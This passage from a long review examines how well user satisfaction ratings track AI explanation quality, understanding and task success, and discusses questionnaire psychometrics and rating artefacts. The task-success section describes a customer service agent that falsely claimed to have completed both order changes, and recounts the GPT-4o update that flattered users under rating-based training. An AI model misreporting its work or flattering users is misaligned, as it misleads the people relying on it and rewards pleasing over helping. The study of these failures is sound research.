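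Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, which is weaker than the correlations of about −.95 that Jian and colleagues had found. Part of the −.70 correlation comes from differences between the videos, since people trusted the well-behaved systems more and distrusted them less. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −.46 among people who had watched the same video.

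The trust and distrust scores also related differently to people's emotions. Positive emotions correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust. Negative emotions correlated more strongly with distrust (.46) than with trust (−.32). If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations in each pair should have been about the same size with opposite signs.

As Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge, the wording of the items could also explain the second factor, because all the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively. People who tend to choose high numbers would score high on both, which would weaken the negative correlation even if there were only one attitude. Reversing the distrust items before averaging partly cancels out the effect of this habit, but scoring trust and distrust separately does not. The study is good evidence that the 12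 answers reflect more than one attitude, but weaker evidence that the additional one is distrust.

Every item in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale is worded positively, so a mix of positive and negative wording cannot create a second factor. But a respondent's habit of agreeing would raise all their answers together. This would increase the average and alpha, and make the scale look more unified than it is.

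*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reached a different conclusion about the same trust questionnaire. In two studies with 270 people each, alpha for all 12 items was .94, and factor analysis again found two factors. The researchers still concluded from the high alpha that the items measured a similar construct and that the total was fit for use, but the two-cluster example shows that this doesn't follow. Better support for using the total is that it strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. A total that combines two factors can be a useful predictor, but it doesn't show which factor accounts for the prediction.

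The same researchers also developed a short version with three items, about being confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. Its alpha was .97, which requires an average correlation between items of about .92. The three items are nearly the same question. The short version may suit someone who has to measure trust many times in one session, but it has no items about distrust.

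### Are newer questionnaires better?

Several newer questionnaires measure similar things. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) presents one about how explainable an AI agent seems. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) covers whole interactions in which a user asks a system for several explanations. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) measures how well people feel they can predict what a system will do. The table compares the evidence about the questionnaires' structure and includes the two older scales for reference.

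| Questionnaire | Items | People who gave ratings | Alpha | Evidence about structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation satisfaction (*Metrics for Explainable AI*) | 8 | 8 | .86 (source of answers unclear) | No factor analysis in the validation |
| Trust (Scharowski and colleagues) | 12 | 1,485 | .94 for trust, .88 for distrust | Two factors fit better than one |
| Explainability (Silva and colleagues) | 30 | 286 | .81 to .83 for three subscales of a shorter version | Three factors, but one total |
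| Experience quality (Wijekoon and colleagues) | 18 | 238 | .96 | One dominant factor |
| Predictability (Schuff and colleagues) | 6 | 200 | .96 | One factor fits well |

Silva and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions with suggestions from a virtual agent. Different groups saw different kinds of explanation, and one group saw none. Afterwards, everyone rated 30 statements, such as "The explanations were useful", from 1 to 7, and the researchers added up the ratings, so totals could range from 30 to 210. The group that saw no explanations averaged 158. The group that saw the probability of each answer averaged 145, and the highest-scoring group averaged 177.

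A total of 158 is well above the middle of the range, which is odd for people rating explanations they never received. They may have treated the agent's suggestions as explanations or relied on a general impression of the agent. Either way, the total cannot reflect only how good the explanations were.

In a factor analysis, Silva and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as transparency, usability and simulatability (whether people could reproduce the agent's reasoning). They used the analysis to cut the questionnaire to 14 items but still recommended a single total score, and they left validating the short version to later work. Combining three factors into one score can be defensible if the factors are closely related or if the researcher wants an index. High alphas for the separate subscales do not show that either condition is met.

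Wijekoon and colleagues started with 40 items, 33 of them from earlier questionnaires including the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They reduced these to 18 through editing and the judgements of 13 specialists. Then 238 participants rated a system that either recommended university courses or assessed welfare applications. Some rated a good version and others a deliberately poor one. The good versions averaged 71 out of 90 and the poor ones 58.

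This is much stronger evidence than the ratings of eight volunteers, although one figure looks wrong. Wijekoon and colleagues report that the groups differed by 1.76 standard deviations, but the p-value of their t-test implies about 0.8. They also trained a classifier to predict which version a person had seen from their answers, and it was right 63% of the time. A simple cut-off on the total should be right about 81% of the time if the difference is 1.76, and about 66% if it is 0.8, so 0.8 is much more plausible.

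Thirty-five people also completed the questionnaire again four weeks later, and their two sets of totals correlated at .76. Alpha cannot show whether totals are stable over time, because people normally answer all the items in one sitting. A person in a good mood may answer every item generously and consistently, then answer them all differently a month later.

The evidence for the questionnaire's four dimensions (learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement) is weaker than the evidence for its single total. The researchers assigned each item to a dimension by agreement among themselves. For instance, they put "The experience helped me build trust in the AI system" under learning. Every item loaded substantially on its assigned dimension, but the paper reports no measures of fit that would show whether four dimensions describe the answers better than one.

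Schuff and colleagues did the most to check how people understood the questions. They wrote 60 items, revised them after comments from six experts, and then asked 25 crowdworkers to rephrase the items and explain their answers. Some crowdworkers said they felt neutral but chose 5 on a seven-point scale, where the middle is 4. The researchers therefore labelled every point in words, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Cronbach's alpha would not have revealed this problem, since people who misread the numbers in the same way each time still give consistent answers.

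The reported statistics are also consistent with each other. Six items with an average correlation of .804 should have an alpha of .961, as the paper reports. A one-factor model met every threshold for fit (RMSEA = .045, SRMR = .010 and CFI = .997). Schuff and colleagues had expected three aspects of predictability, but scores for the three correlated at .88 to .90, and a three-factor model fitted only slightly better. Schuff and colleagues sensibly recommend averaging all six items.

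The fit is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 200 people to choose the final six items and to test their structure. The items may also be too alike. Wijekoon and colleagues treat a correlation of .80 or more between two items as a sign of redundancy, and the average correlation here was just above .80. The scores also correlated at .86 with an earlier questionnaire about transparency, understandability and predictability, so the scale may measure much the same thing as that questionnaire, even though it has one clear factor.

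In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) adapted the System Causability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire about the quality of explanations. They translated it into Italian and back, asked for judgements of the items' content and interviewed users. Checks like these can show that readers understand the questions, but not that their answers measure a single quantity. According to Wijekoon and colleagues, the original scale was validated only in one small medical pilot study.

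Each of the newer questionnaires measures something different from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, so none is a direct replacement for it. A researcher who wants to keep the satisfaction items can test their structure in the same way. Scharowski and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 20 responses for each quantity the model estimates. A two-factor model of eight items has 17 such quantities (eight loadings, eight error variances and the correlation between the factors), so the test would need about 340 people.

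Most studies of explanations are smaller than that, but researchers can still report the average for each item beside the total, which takes one extra table. In the gardener's case, the item averages would show that one explanation helped her understand the assistant and the other helped her use it, even though their totals would be the same.

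## Do satisfied users understand more or get their task done?

Developers often use satisfaction scores to judge whether users understand a system and whether they completed their task. Several groups of researchers have collected both satisfaction ratings and test results, and in most cases a short satisfaction questionnaire would have been a poor replacement for the more expensive tests.

### Explanations without information

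In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 participants in the United States decided when fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends largely on how long someone will live. The right answers came from a pension calculator.

Participants practised on ten scenarios. After each one, they all saw the best age to claim and how many years off their own choice had been. A third of them saw nothing else. Another third also received an empty explanation from an "AI agent", for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. For the same scenario, the remaining third learned that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new scenarios without explanations.

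People who had read informative explanations were off by 2.52 years on average in the test, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty ones. This difference of about 0.6 standard deviations is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = .0025). Satisfaction with the agent differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, so satisfaction ratings would have given a developer almost no help in choosing between the two kinds of explanation.

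The benefit of informative explanations over no explanation is less certain. The group given no explanation was off by 2.87 years, which was not significantly worse than the informative group (p = .073), but the difference in the bonuses people earned was significant (p = .036). Each year of error took away a quarter of the full bonus, so errors beyond four years did not reduce it further.

The claim that both kinds of explanation were equally satisfying should also be read cautiously. The researchers tested whether the two average ratings were within half a point of each other on the seven-point scale, and the result was only just significant (p = .048). Two of the three items behind these averages asked whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it. Three other items asked whether its explanations had helped, such as by making the scenarios easier to understand, which is closer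 to the feeling of understanding that explanation satisfaction is supposed to be. Informative explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on these items, but the difference was not significant (p = .091). With 63 people per group, the experiment had less than a 40% chance of detecting a difference of that size. It therefore provides good evidence that people can enjoy an uninformative agent, but weak evidence that they cannot tell it is uninformative.

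Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who were more satisfied with the practice section made smaller errors in the test (r = −.39), and so did those who found the explanations more helpful (r = −.32). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (r = −.07). But people gave all these ratings after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus for every choice. Someone who had just earned very little had good reason to say the practice had not prepared them well. If the researchers had asked before the test, they could have found out how well people judge their own understanding before they see their results.

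### Feeling that one understands

The 200 participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* got no feedback on their test answers before they rated their understanding. In the test, a form of forward simulation, they had to predict whether a simulated AI would put a wavy line in class A or class B. One short stretch of each line had a peak if the AI's answer was A and a valley if it was B. Similar peaks and valleys appeared all along the line, so participants needed a heatmap, a coloured overlay, to find the stretch that indicated the answer. For one group, the heatmap marked the right stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place.

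Participants did 20 practice rounds with feedback, then made 20 predictions without it. Those with correct heatmaps were right 69.0% of the time, compared with 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% for the other groups and 50% for guessing. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, nobody was right more than 75% of the time. Yet 40% and 37% of the people in those groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with correct heatmaps.

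The ratings also poorly predicted which individuals had understood. The five satisfaction items correlated strongly with one another, but their correlations with people's accuracy, averaged across the groups, were no higher than .24. The correlations were .28 to .43 for people with correct heatmaps and mostly near zero for everyone else.

This pattern could mean that people judge their understanding badly when explanations are flawed. But the two worst groups had hardly any understanding to judge. If everyone guesses all 20 answers, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11.2 percentage points. The standard deviation in the 55% group was 12.5 points, so luck accounted for about 80% of the variance. Even if everyone in that group had judged their understanding perfectly, their ratings would have correlated with their scores at only about .45 (the square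 root of the remaining 0.2).

The group with 85% overlap is more informative, because its scores varied much more and most of its correlations were still near zero. But it had only 51 members, so the margin of error around a correlation of zero is about .28, and its difference from the group with correct heatmaps could be due to chance. The two worst groups provide evidence that doesn't depend on correlations. More than a third of these people felt they understood the system, even though they predicted its answers little better than random guessing would.

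Predicting an AI's answers is only part of understanding it. Of the 23 people with correct heatmaps who got at least 80% of their predictions right, 12 could describe the rule, nine described a different rule and two reported no pattern. If any of the 11 who didn't describe the rule correctly gave a low rating for understanding, that rating may have been more accurate than the prediction test.

According to *Beyond Satisfaction*, Buçinca and colleagues argued in 2020 that neither subjective ratings nor tests of people's mental models are good predictors of how much explanations help a person and an AI perform together. To find out whether a system helps people finish their work, researchers therefore have to check the work people do with it.

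### Satisfaction and task success

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, checked this for AI customer service agents. The agents handled requests to a shop or an airline, such as changing an order, and a largely rule-based program then examined the records to see whether each task had succeeded. Language models played the customers, who ranged from cooperative to rude. Three people read 150 of the conversations and rated them from 1 to 7. The table counts a conversation as satisfying if its combined rating was at least 5. The second row can be calculated from the other two.

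| Conversations | Task failed | Task succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfying | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

Satisfying conversations failed as often as the others, so a high rating was no evidence of success. The researchers chose a sample in which most tasks had failed, so the 57.5% figure does not estimate how often tasks fail for satisfied customers in general.

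With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true difference between the first two rows could be as large as 18 points in either direction. Across the full range of ratings, which gives a more precise estimate, satisfaction correlated with success at −.147 (95% confidence interval about −.30 to .01). A useful positive relationship in this sample is therefore very unlikely.

Disagreement among the raters cannot explain the result, because their agreement was .79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also rated each conversation for respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these ratings correlated with task success more strongly than .17 in either direction. The five ratings correlated with one another at .61 to .97, so Bodhwani and colleagues treated them as roughly one impression that the interaction had felt good.

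In one conversation, a customer wanted to change all pending T-shirt orders to a small purple shirt. The agent said it had made both changes, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, but the agent had left one of the orders unchanged. Nobody could have known this from the chat alone. A real customer would probably also have been satisfied when the chat ended, but much less satisfied when the wrong shirt arrived.

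The instructions further weakened the link between ratings and task success. The panel was told to rate the feeling of being served rather than the mechanics, and was warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Raters who followed these instructions would have ignored some failures they noticed. The experiment therefore tests a form of satisfaction that is unusually separate from task success, whereas customers filling in an ordinary feedback form can mark an agent down for not helping them.

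Satisfaction also depended on the type of customer. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious customers and with sceptical ones who haggled over every fee, but average satisfaction differed by 1.2 points. A language model playing an ordinary shopper gave these ratings based only on the chat.

A second AI judge saw the customer's goal and every action the agent took. In a larger and more typical set of conversations, 40.2% had failed. The failure rate was 20.0% among the conversations this judge approved and 32.7% among those the AI shopper approved. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it can see rather than on how capable it is. But they also asked the second judge a different question, whether the agent had followed the rules and resolved the task, while they asked the AI shopper how the chat had felt. They could have separated the effect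 of the evidence from the effect of the question by showing the AI shopper the same evidence without changing its question.

The better-informed judge's advantage was also much smaller on the panel's own 150 conversations. Two versions of the judge, built on different language models, approved sets of conversations with failure rates of 47.6% and 50.9%, compared with 57.3% across all 150.

The strongest version of the researchers' claim, that satisfaction carries essentially no information about success, does not hold throughout their own data. In one comparison, they had another company's model play the customers in place of the original one. Of the conversations that satisfied these AI customers, 69.8% failed, a somewhat lower share than the roughly 79% of all conversations that failed (the average success rate was 0.21). With the original customers, 52.9% of the satisfying conversations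 failed, compared with about 68% of all conversations.

The panel's result may not apply to real customers for other reasons. The three panel members had no money or time at stake in the conversations they read, and the customers were simulated. The sample also included four agents that the researchers had deliberately impaired. One of them always stopped after six steps and completed none of its tasks, but the panel gave it the second-highest average rating of the 12 agents. A real customer cut off halfway through a request would be unlikely to rate it so highly. The other three impaired agents did get the three lowest averages, so satisfaction ratings can help identify bad systems even where they are a poor guide to individual conversations.

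Bodhwani and colleagues found some of the same problem in maths tutoring. Twelve of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 ended in a wrong answer. One problem asked for the total number of passes when 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The AI tutor answered 165, although its own working implied the correct answer, 330, and the person rated the conversation 10 out of 10. Satisfied learners can therefore leave with a wrong answer, but we can't tell whether they did better than the rest without the failure rate for lower-rated conversations.

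### A false answer or none

The customer service panel could not see many of the failures, so its members may have been satisfied only because they were misinformed. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how satisfied people are with answers they have some reason to doubt. The researchers showed 599 people an AI's responses to 18 general questions, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum. Some of the answers were true. For the others, the researchers had language models change important facts while keeping the answer believable.

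In four of the five groups, the AI also refused to answer two or four of the questions. It either said only that it could not answer or added a short reason, such as finding conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response, and the accuracy of every answer, from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages.

| Group | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: refusals | Accuracy: true answers | Accuracy: false answers |
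|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals with reasons | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four refusals with reasons | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

People rated false answers 0.7 to 0.8 points below true ones for satisfaction, but 1.1 to 1.8 points above refusals. They also rated false answers 0.8 to 0.9 points below true ones for accuracy. Based on the reported test statistics, the gap between true and false answers was large for both ratings, at about 0.8 standard deviations for satisfaction and 0.9 for accuracy. These standard deviations measure how much the gap varied from person to person.

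People rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, but still found refusals far less satisfying than false answers. Their preference for false answers over refusals was therefore not simply a failure to notice errors. A refusal contains no false statement, so concern for accuracy alone cannot explain its low score, and people also valued getting an answer.

Participants may not have known that the answers they preferred were false. False answers scored just above the middle of the scale for accuracy, so many participants seem to have thought they might be right. An answer that might be right can reasonably seem more useful than none, particularly when believing a false one has no consequences, as in this experiment. To find out how people feel about answers they are sure are wrong, someone could analyse only the false answers that participants rated 1 for accuracy. Nahar and colleagues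 have published the data needed for this.

People also had good reason to be dissatisfied with the refusals. All the questions had established answers, so an AI that declined to say whether tap water is safe to drink may have seemed incompetent rather than careful. When the AI refused only two questions, giving a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

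Asked afterwards about refusals in general, participants were neutral on average about whether they would rather get some answer from an AI than none (3.03 out of 5). Overall ratings of the system also hardly differed between groups, whether or not it had refused. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones, which put them at greater risk from an AI that always answered.

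A developer who judged the system by average satisfaction would have a reason to replace refusals with wrong guesses. In the group with four unexplained refusals, seven true answers and seven false ones, average satisfaction works out at 2.91. If the AI had given false answers instead of refusing, and people had rated them like the other false answers, the average would have risen to 3.31, with 11 false answers instead of 7.

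### Training on users' ratings

A company can create a similar incentive by training a model on its users' ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

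For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses. In a follow-up post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the new signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

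Users' ratings influenced the model's release as well as its training. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company launched it because users had evaluated it favourably in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product.

The company itself gave this explanation, without figures or an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings. Users also complained about the flattery, so the episode does not simply show that they prefer it. People may like a flattering reply when they rate it but dislike the habit after seeing it many times. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction could help with that, but it would not catch harm that users never notice, such as a bad decision they still think was good.

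### Satisfaction as a goal

Satisfaction is also worth measuring for its own sake. Customers would rather deal with a pleasant agent than a rude one, even if both change the order correctly, and someone who chats with an AI for amusement may have no other task to complete. Bodhwani and colleagues regard satisfaction as a valid measure of experience and recommend that developers check both satisfaction and success before releasing an agent.

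Companies have a commercial reason to care about satisfaction, since satisfied users should be more likely to come back. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, cite an established model in which people keep using a technology if they are satisfied with it, and their satisfaction depends on how well it has met their expectations. They did not test this, because they surveyed people once instead of following them over time. Their 388 responses came mostly from online communities interested in technology.

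Awan and colleagues found that users of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek reported similar satisfaction, although the systems performed very differently on benchmarks. This may be because people who dislike an assistant stop using it, so those who remain tend to be fairly satisfied. Leaving was easy for these respondents, since 82% of those with complete data used at least two assistants. Habit also seems to matter. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. These results give a company some reason to track satisfaction among its own users, but little reason to treat it as a measure of how capable its system is.

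Even if satisfaction predicts use, people may keep using a system that fails them. The customer service panel's ratings of whether they would return correlated slightly negatively with task success (−.17). This could easily be due to chance, since it was one of five related ratings tested, but it is no evidence that people were more willing to return to agents that completed the task.

### When satisfaction tracks performance

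Usability researchers have compared satisfaction with performance for much longer than AI researchers have. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, calculated correlations from the raw data of 73 studies. Satisfaction correlated at .164 with effectiveness (measures such as the number of errors) and at .196 with efficiency (measures such as time taken). Both margins of error are about .06, so the relationships are weak but real, and they did not change when tasks were more complex.

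A correlation of .164 is weak. If half of all users succeeded at a task and half were satisfied, about 58% of the satisfied users would have succeeded, compared with 42% of the others. Satisfaction would therefore give some information about success, but a developer who assumed that every satisfied user had succeeded would be wrong about two in five of them.

Sauro and Lewis found much stronger relationships in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009). Across 90 usability tests, common measures, including satisfaction, correlated at .44 to .60 when compared task by task. In the same example, correlations of that size would mean that 72% to 80% of satisfied users succeeded. The correlations were weaker when users rated their satisfaction with the whole test instead of a single task. Sauro and Lewis concluded that the measures reflect one general attribute, usability, with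 an objective and a subjective side.

*Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) explains that the first analysis drew on published scientific studies and the second on a large set of industrial tests. Later work has not settled on the higher figures. *Shaking the usability tree*, for example, still describes the relationships among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction as unstable and weak.

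The difference is probably due in part to when people are asked. Someone who has just failed to find a product on a website can take that failure into account when rating the task. A rating of the whole test, like any system-level rating, depends on what the person remembers.

Someone who cannot find a product also knows that they have failed, but users of AI systems often don't know when they have. The customer with the unchanged T-shirt order would have had no reason to complain at the end of the chat. By contrast, the participants who rated their pension practice after seeing their test results gave ratings that tracked their errors fairly well. The higher usability correlations are therefore a reasonable guide for AI tools whose results users can see at once, such as a program that either runs or crashes. When the outcome appears only later, researchers can ask again once users know what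 happened.

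## When is a gap between two ratings a statistical artefact?

Hornbæk and Law found a correlation of .164 between satisfaction and effectiveness. This could mean that the two are only weakly related, but it could also come from a close relationship measured badly, or from studies in which nearly everyone was satisfied. A strong correlation can be an artefact too, since ratings of two different things can correlate because the same person gave both on the same form.

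### Unreliable ratings

Random errors in a rating are unrelated to anything else a researcher measures, so they weaken every correlation that involves the rating. Classical test theory gives the size of this loss, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose the true correlation between correctness and reasonableness is .60. If the correctness ratings have a reliability of .80 and the reasonableness ratings .50, a researcher should expect to observe a correlation of .60 × √(.80 × .50), or .38. Now suppose satisfaction also has a true correlation of .60 with correctness, but its ratings have a reliability of .90. The expected observed correlation is then .51. The researcher might conclude that correctness is more closely related to satisfaction than to reasonableness, when the correlations differ only because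 the satisfaction ratings are more reliable than the reasonableness ratings.

This mistake is likely when a study has several satisfaction items but only one reasonableness item. A careless answer barely changes an average of eight items, but it determines the whole score when there is only one. Four reasonableness items with a reliability of .50 each would have a combined reliability of .80 (4 × .50 / (1 + 3 × .50)), and the expected correlation with correctness would rise from .38 to .48. This works only if the four items measure the same thing.

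Alpha also can't be calculated for a single item, so the researcher has to estimate the item's reliability another way, such as by comparing several people's ratings of the same output. Many researchers report no such estimate. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 did not report a chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters.

Unreliable ratings can greatly reduce a correlation. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's estimates of how safe places look in images with people's ratings. One person's rating had a reliability of only about .14, so even a perfect model could correlate with it at no more than about .37 (the square root of .14). With ten ratings per image, the limit would be .78. The study had 7.4 ratings per image on average, which gave a limit of .737. The observed correlation was .262,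 and dividing it by .737 gives a corrected correlation of .355. The unreliability therefore lowered the correlation, but it would have been weak even with perfectly reliable ratings.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used 80 people's ratings of how fluently learners spoke a second language. One person's ratings had a reliability of .371, and the average of all 80 had a reliability of .979. If everyone was judging the same quality, the formula predicts a correlation of √(.371 × .979), or .60, between one person's ratings and the average, which is close to the measured correlation of .62.

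Researchers can also use the formula to check whether unreliability could explain a weak correlation. A true correlation of .60 would shrink to Hornbæk and Law's .164 only if both measures had a reliability of about .27. Satisfaction questionnaires usually have much higher reported reliabilities, so unreliability alone probably doesn't explain the weak correlation.

The correction assumes that errors in the two ratings are unrelated. Someone in a good mood may rate both correctness and satisfaction too high, which makes the observed correlation too strong, and the correction then inflates it further. The correction also can't help when raters interpret "reasonable" differently, because averaging many ratings then produces a reliable score that mixes answers to different questions.

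### Too little variation

Two ratings can rise and fall together only if both vary. In these invented ratings of eight outputs, people are generally more satisfied with outputs they consider more correct.

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Satisfaction rating | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Across all eight outputs, the correlation is .92. A researcher who tested only a good system would see only outputs 5 to 8 and find a correlation of exactly zero, because the sample would contain no bad outputs, which people like less than good ones.

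Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, and the standard deviation of one rating shrinks to a fraction *u* of its full size, a correlation of *r* becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of .60 falls to .35 when the standard deviation halves, and to .18 when it falls to a quarter.

The top of a rating scale can cause the same problem even when the outputs differ in quality. A rater who gives a good answer 7 out of 7 cannot rate an excellent one higher. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) analyses ratings of news summaries in which most raters gave a 7 very often. Pairs of raters gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time. But agreement corrected for chance was only .50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, because two people who both use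 7 most of the time will often match by chance. The raters may have been unable to tell the summaries apart, or nearly all the summaries may have been accurate.

Developers often have to compare outputs of nearly equal quality, because they mostly test a new system against the best existing one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied ROUGE, which scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. When two systems differed by less than 0.5 points on one version of ROUGE, the scores had almost no relation to which system people preferred. The average improvement that papers reported on a standard dataset was also 0.5 points. A metric could therefore look reliable when tested on very different systems but be little help in choosing between the similar ones researchers usually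 compare.

A wide range can also mislead. Adding one terrible output, rated 1 for both correctness and satisfaction, to outputs 5 to 8 raises the correlation between the two ratings from 0 to .96. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that a few extremely good or bad systems can inflate a correlation in the same way. Researchers who include a deliberately broken system should also report the correlation without it.

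### Single outputs or whole systems?

Two measures can be related across individual outputs but not across systems, or the other way round. In the table, six invented systems each produce four outputs. Users rate their satisfaction with each output and experts score its accuracy, both from 1 to 7.

| System | Satisfaction with each output | Accuracy of each output | Average satisfaction | Average accuracy |
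|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 2, 6, 2, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3, 3, 7, 7 | 3, 7, 3, 7 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 3 | 5 |

System A has two satisfying outputs and two unsatisfying ones, and one output in each pair is accurate. Systems B and C have the same pattern. Across all 12 outputs, satisfaction and accuracy correlate at only .14, but average satisfaction ranks the three systems perfectly by accuracy, because averaging cancels out the differences between outputs and leaves the differences between systems.

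In systems D, E and F, the outputs that satisfy users most are also the most accurate, and satisfaction and accuracy correlate at .58 across the 12 outputs. But average satisfaction ranks the systems in the reverse order of their accuracy. This could happen if D's friendly tone added two points to every satisfaction rating and F's brusque tone subtracted two.

A company deciding which system to release needs measures that agree across systems, especially ones as similar as its candidates. Someone deciding whether to rely on one answer, or which conversations to send to a human for review, needs measures that agree across individual outputs. Training a model on ratings often involves comparing several replies to the same prompt, so the measures have to agree within each prompt.

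These last two levels need different calculations from the first, and *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for both. To compare systems, the researcher averages each system's scores and then calculates one correlation from those averages. To compare replies to the same prompt, the researcher calculates a correlation across each prompt's replies and then averages the correlations.

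Published correlations between satisfaction and success differ widely, which may be partly because some are calculated across individual conversations and others across model averages. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) found a correlation of just .26 between how far people got with a task and their ratings, in about 5,000 conversations with assistants that guide people through practical tasks. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of .87 between task progress and satisfaction, apparently across model averages. The studies also used different assistants and tasks, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from averaging.

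Even with a correlation of .87, ratings can put similar systems in the wrong order. In *Putting HUMANS first*, one system completed 64.1% of task steps and received an average satisfaction rating of 4.27 out of 6, while another completed 61.2% and received 4.43. An AI judge used by Bodhwani and colleagues ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as their task success (a correlation of .94), but it picked the worse agent in 31% of close pairs. In single conversations, satisfaction was unrelated to success.

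System-level correlations are often imprecise because studies compare few systems. Two unrelated measures have a one in six chance of putting three systems in the same order. Deutsch and colleagues cite a 95% confidence interval of −.09 to .84 for the correlation between human ratings and a version of ROUGE, based on 16 summarisation systems and 100 articles, so the metric could be useless or very good.

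### Strict and lenient raters

System A may have lower ratings than system B because it is worse or because stricter people rated it. A many-facet Rasch model estimates how good each output is and how strict each rater is at the same time. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used, the probability of a rating of *k*, compared with the rating just below it, is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

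Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the item, and ρ is the rater's severity. The threshold τₖ is how hard it is to move from one rating to the next. Each rater has their own thresholds, so the model can also be used to identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

Suppose δ and τₖ are both zero and an output has a quality of 1. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, so this rater gives the higher of the two neighbouring ratings about 82% of the time. For a strict rater with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is 0, so the two ratings are equally likely. The same is true when the lenient rater judges a worse output, with a quality of −0.5. A single rating is therefore not enough to tell whether a strict rater judged a good output or a lenient rater judged a mediocre one.

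The model separates rater severity from output quality by using outputs that several people have rated. If one person consistently rates the same outputs lower than others do, the model attributes the difference to severity and adjusts for it in that person's other ratings. This correction is impossible without overlap. If one team rates only system A and another rates only system B, low ratings for A could come from a strict team or a bad system, and the data can't show which.

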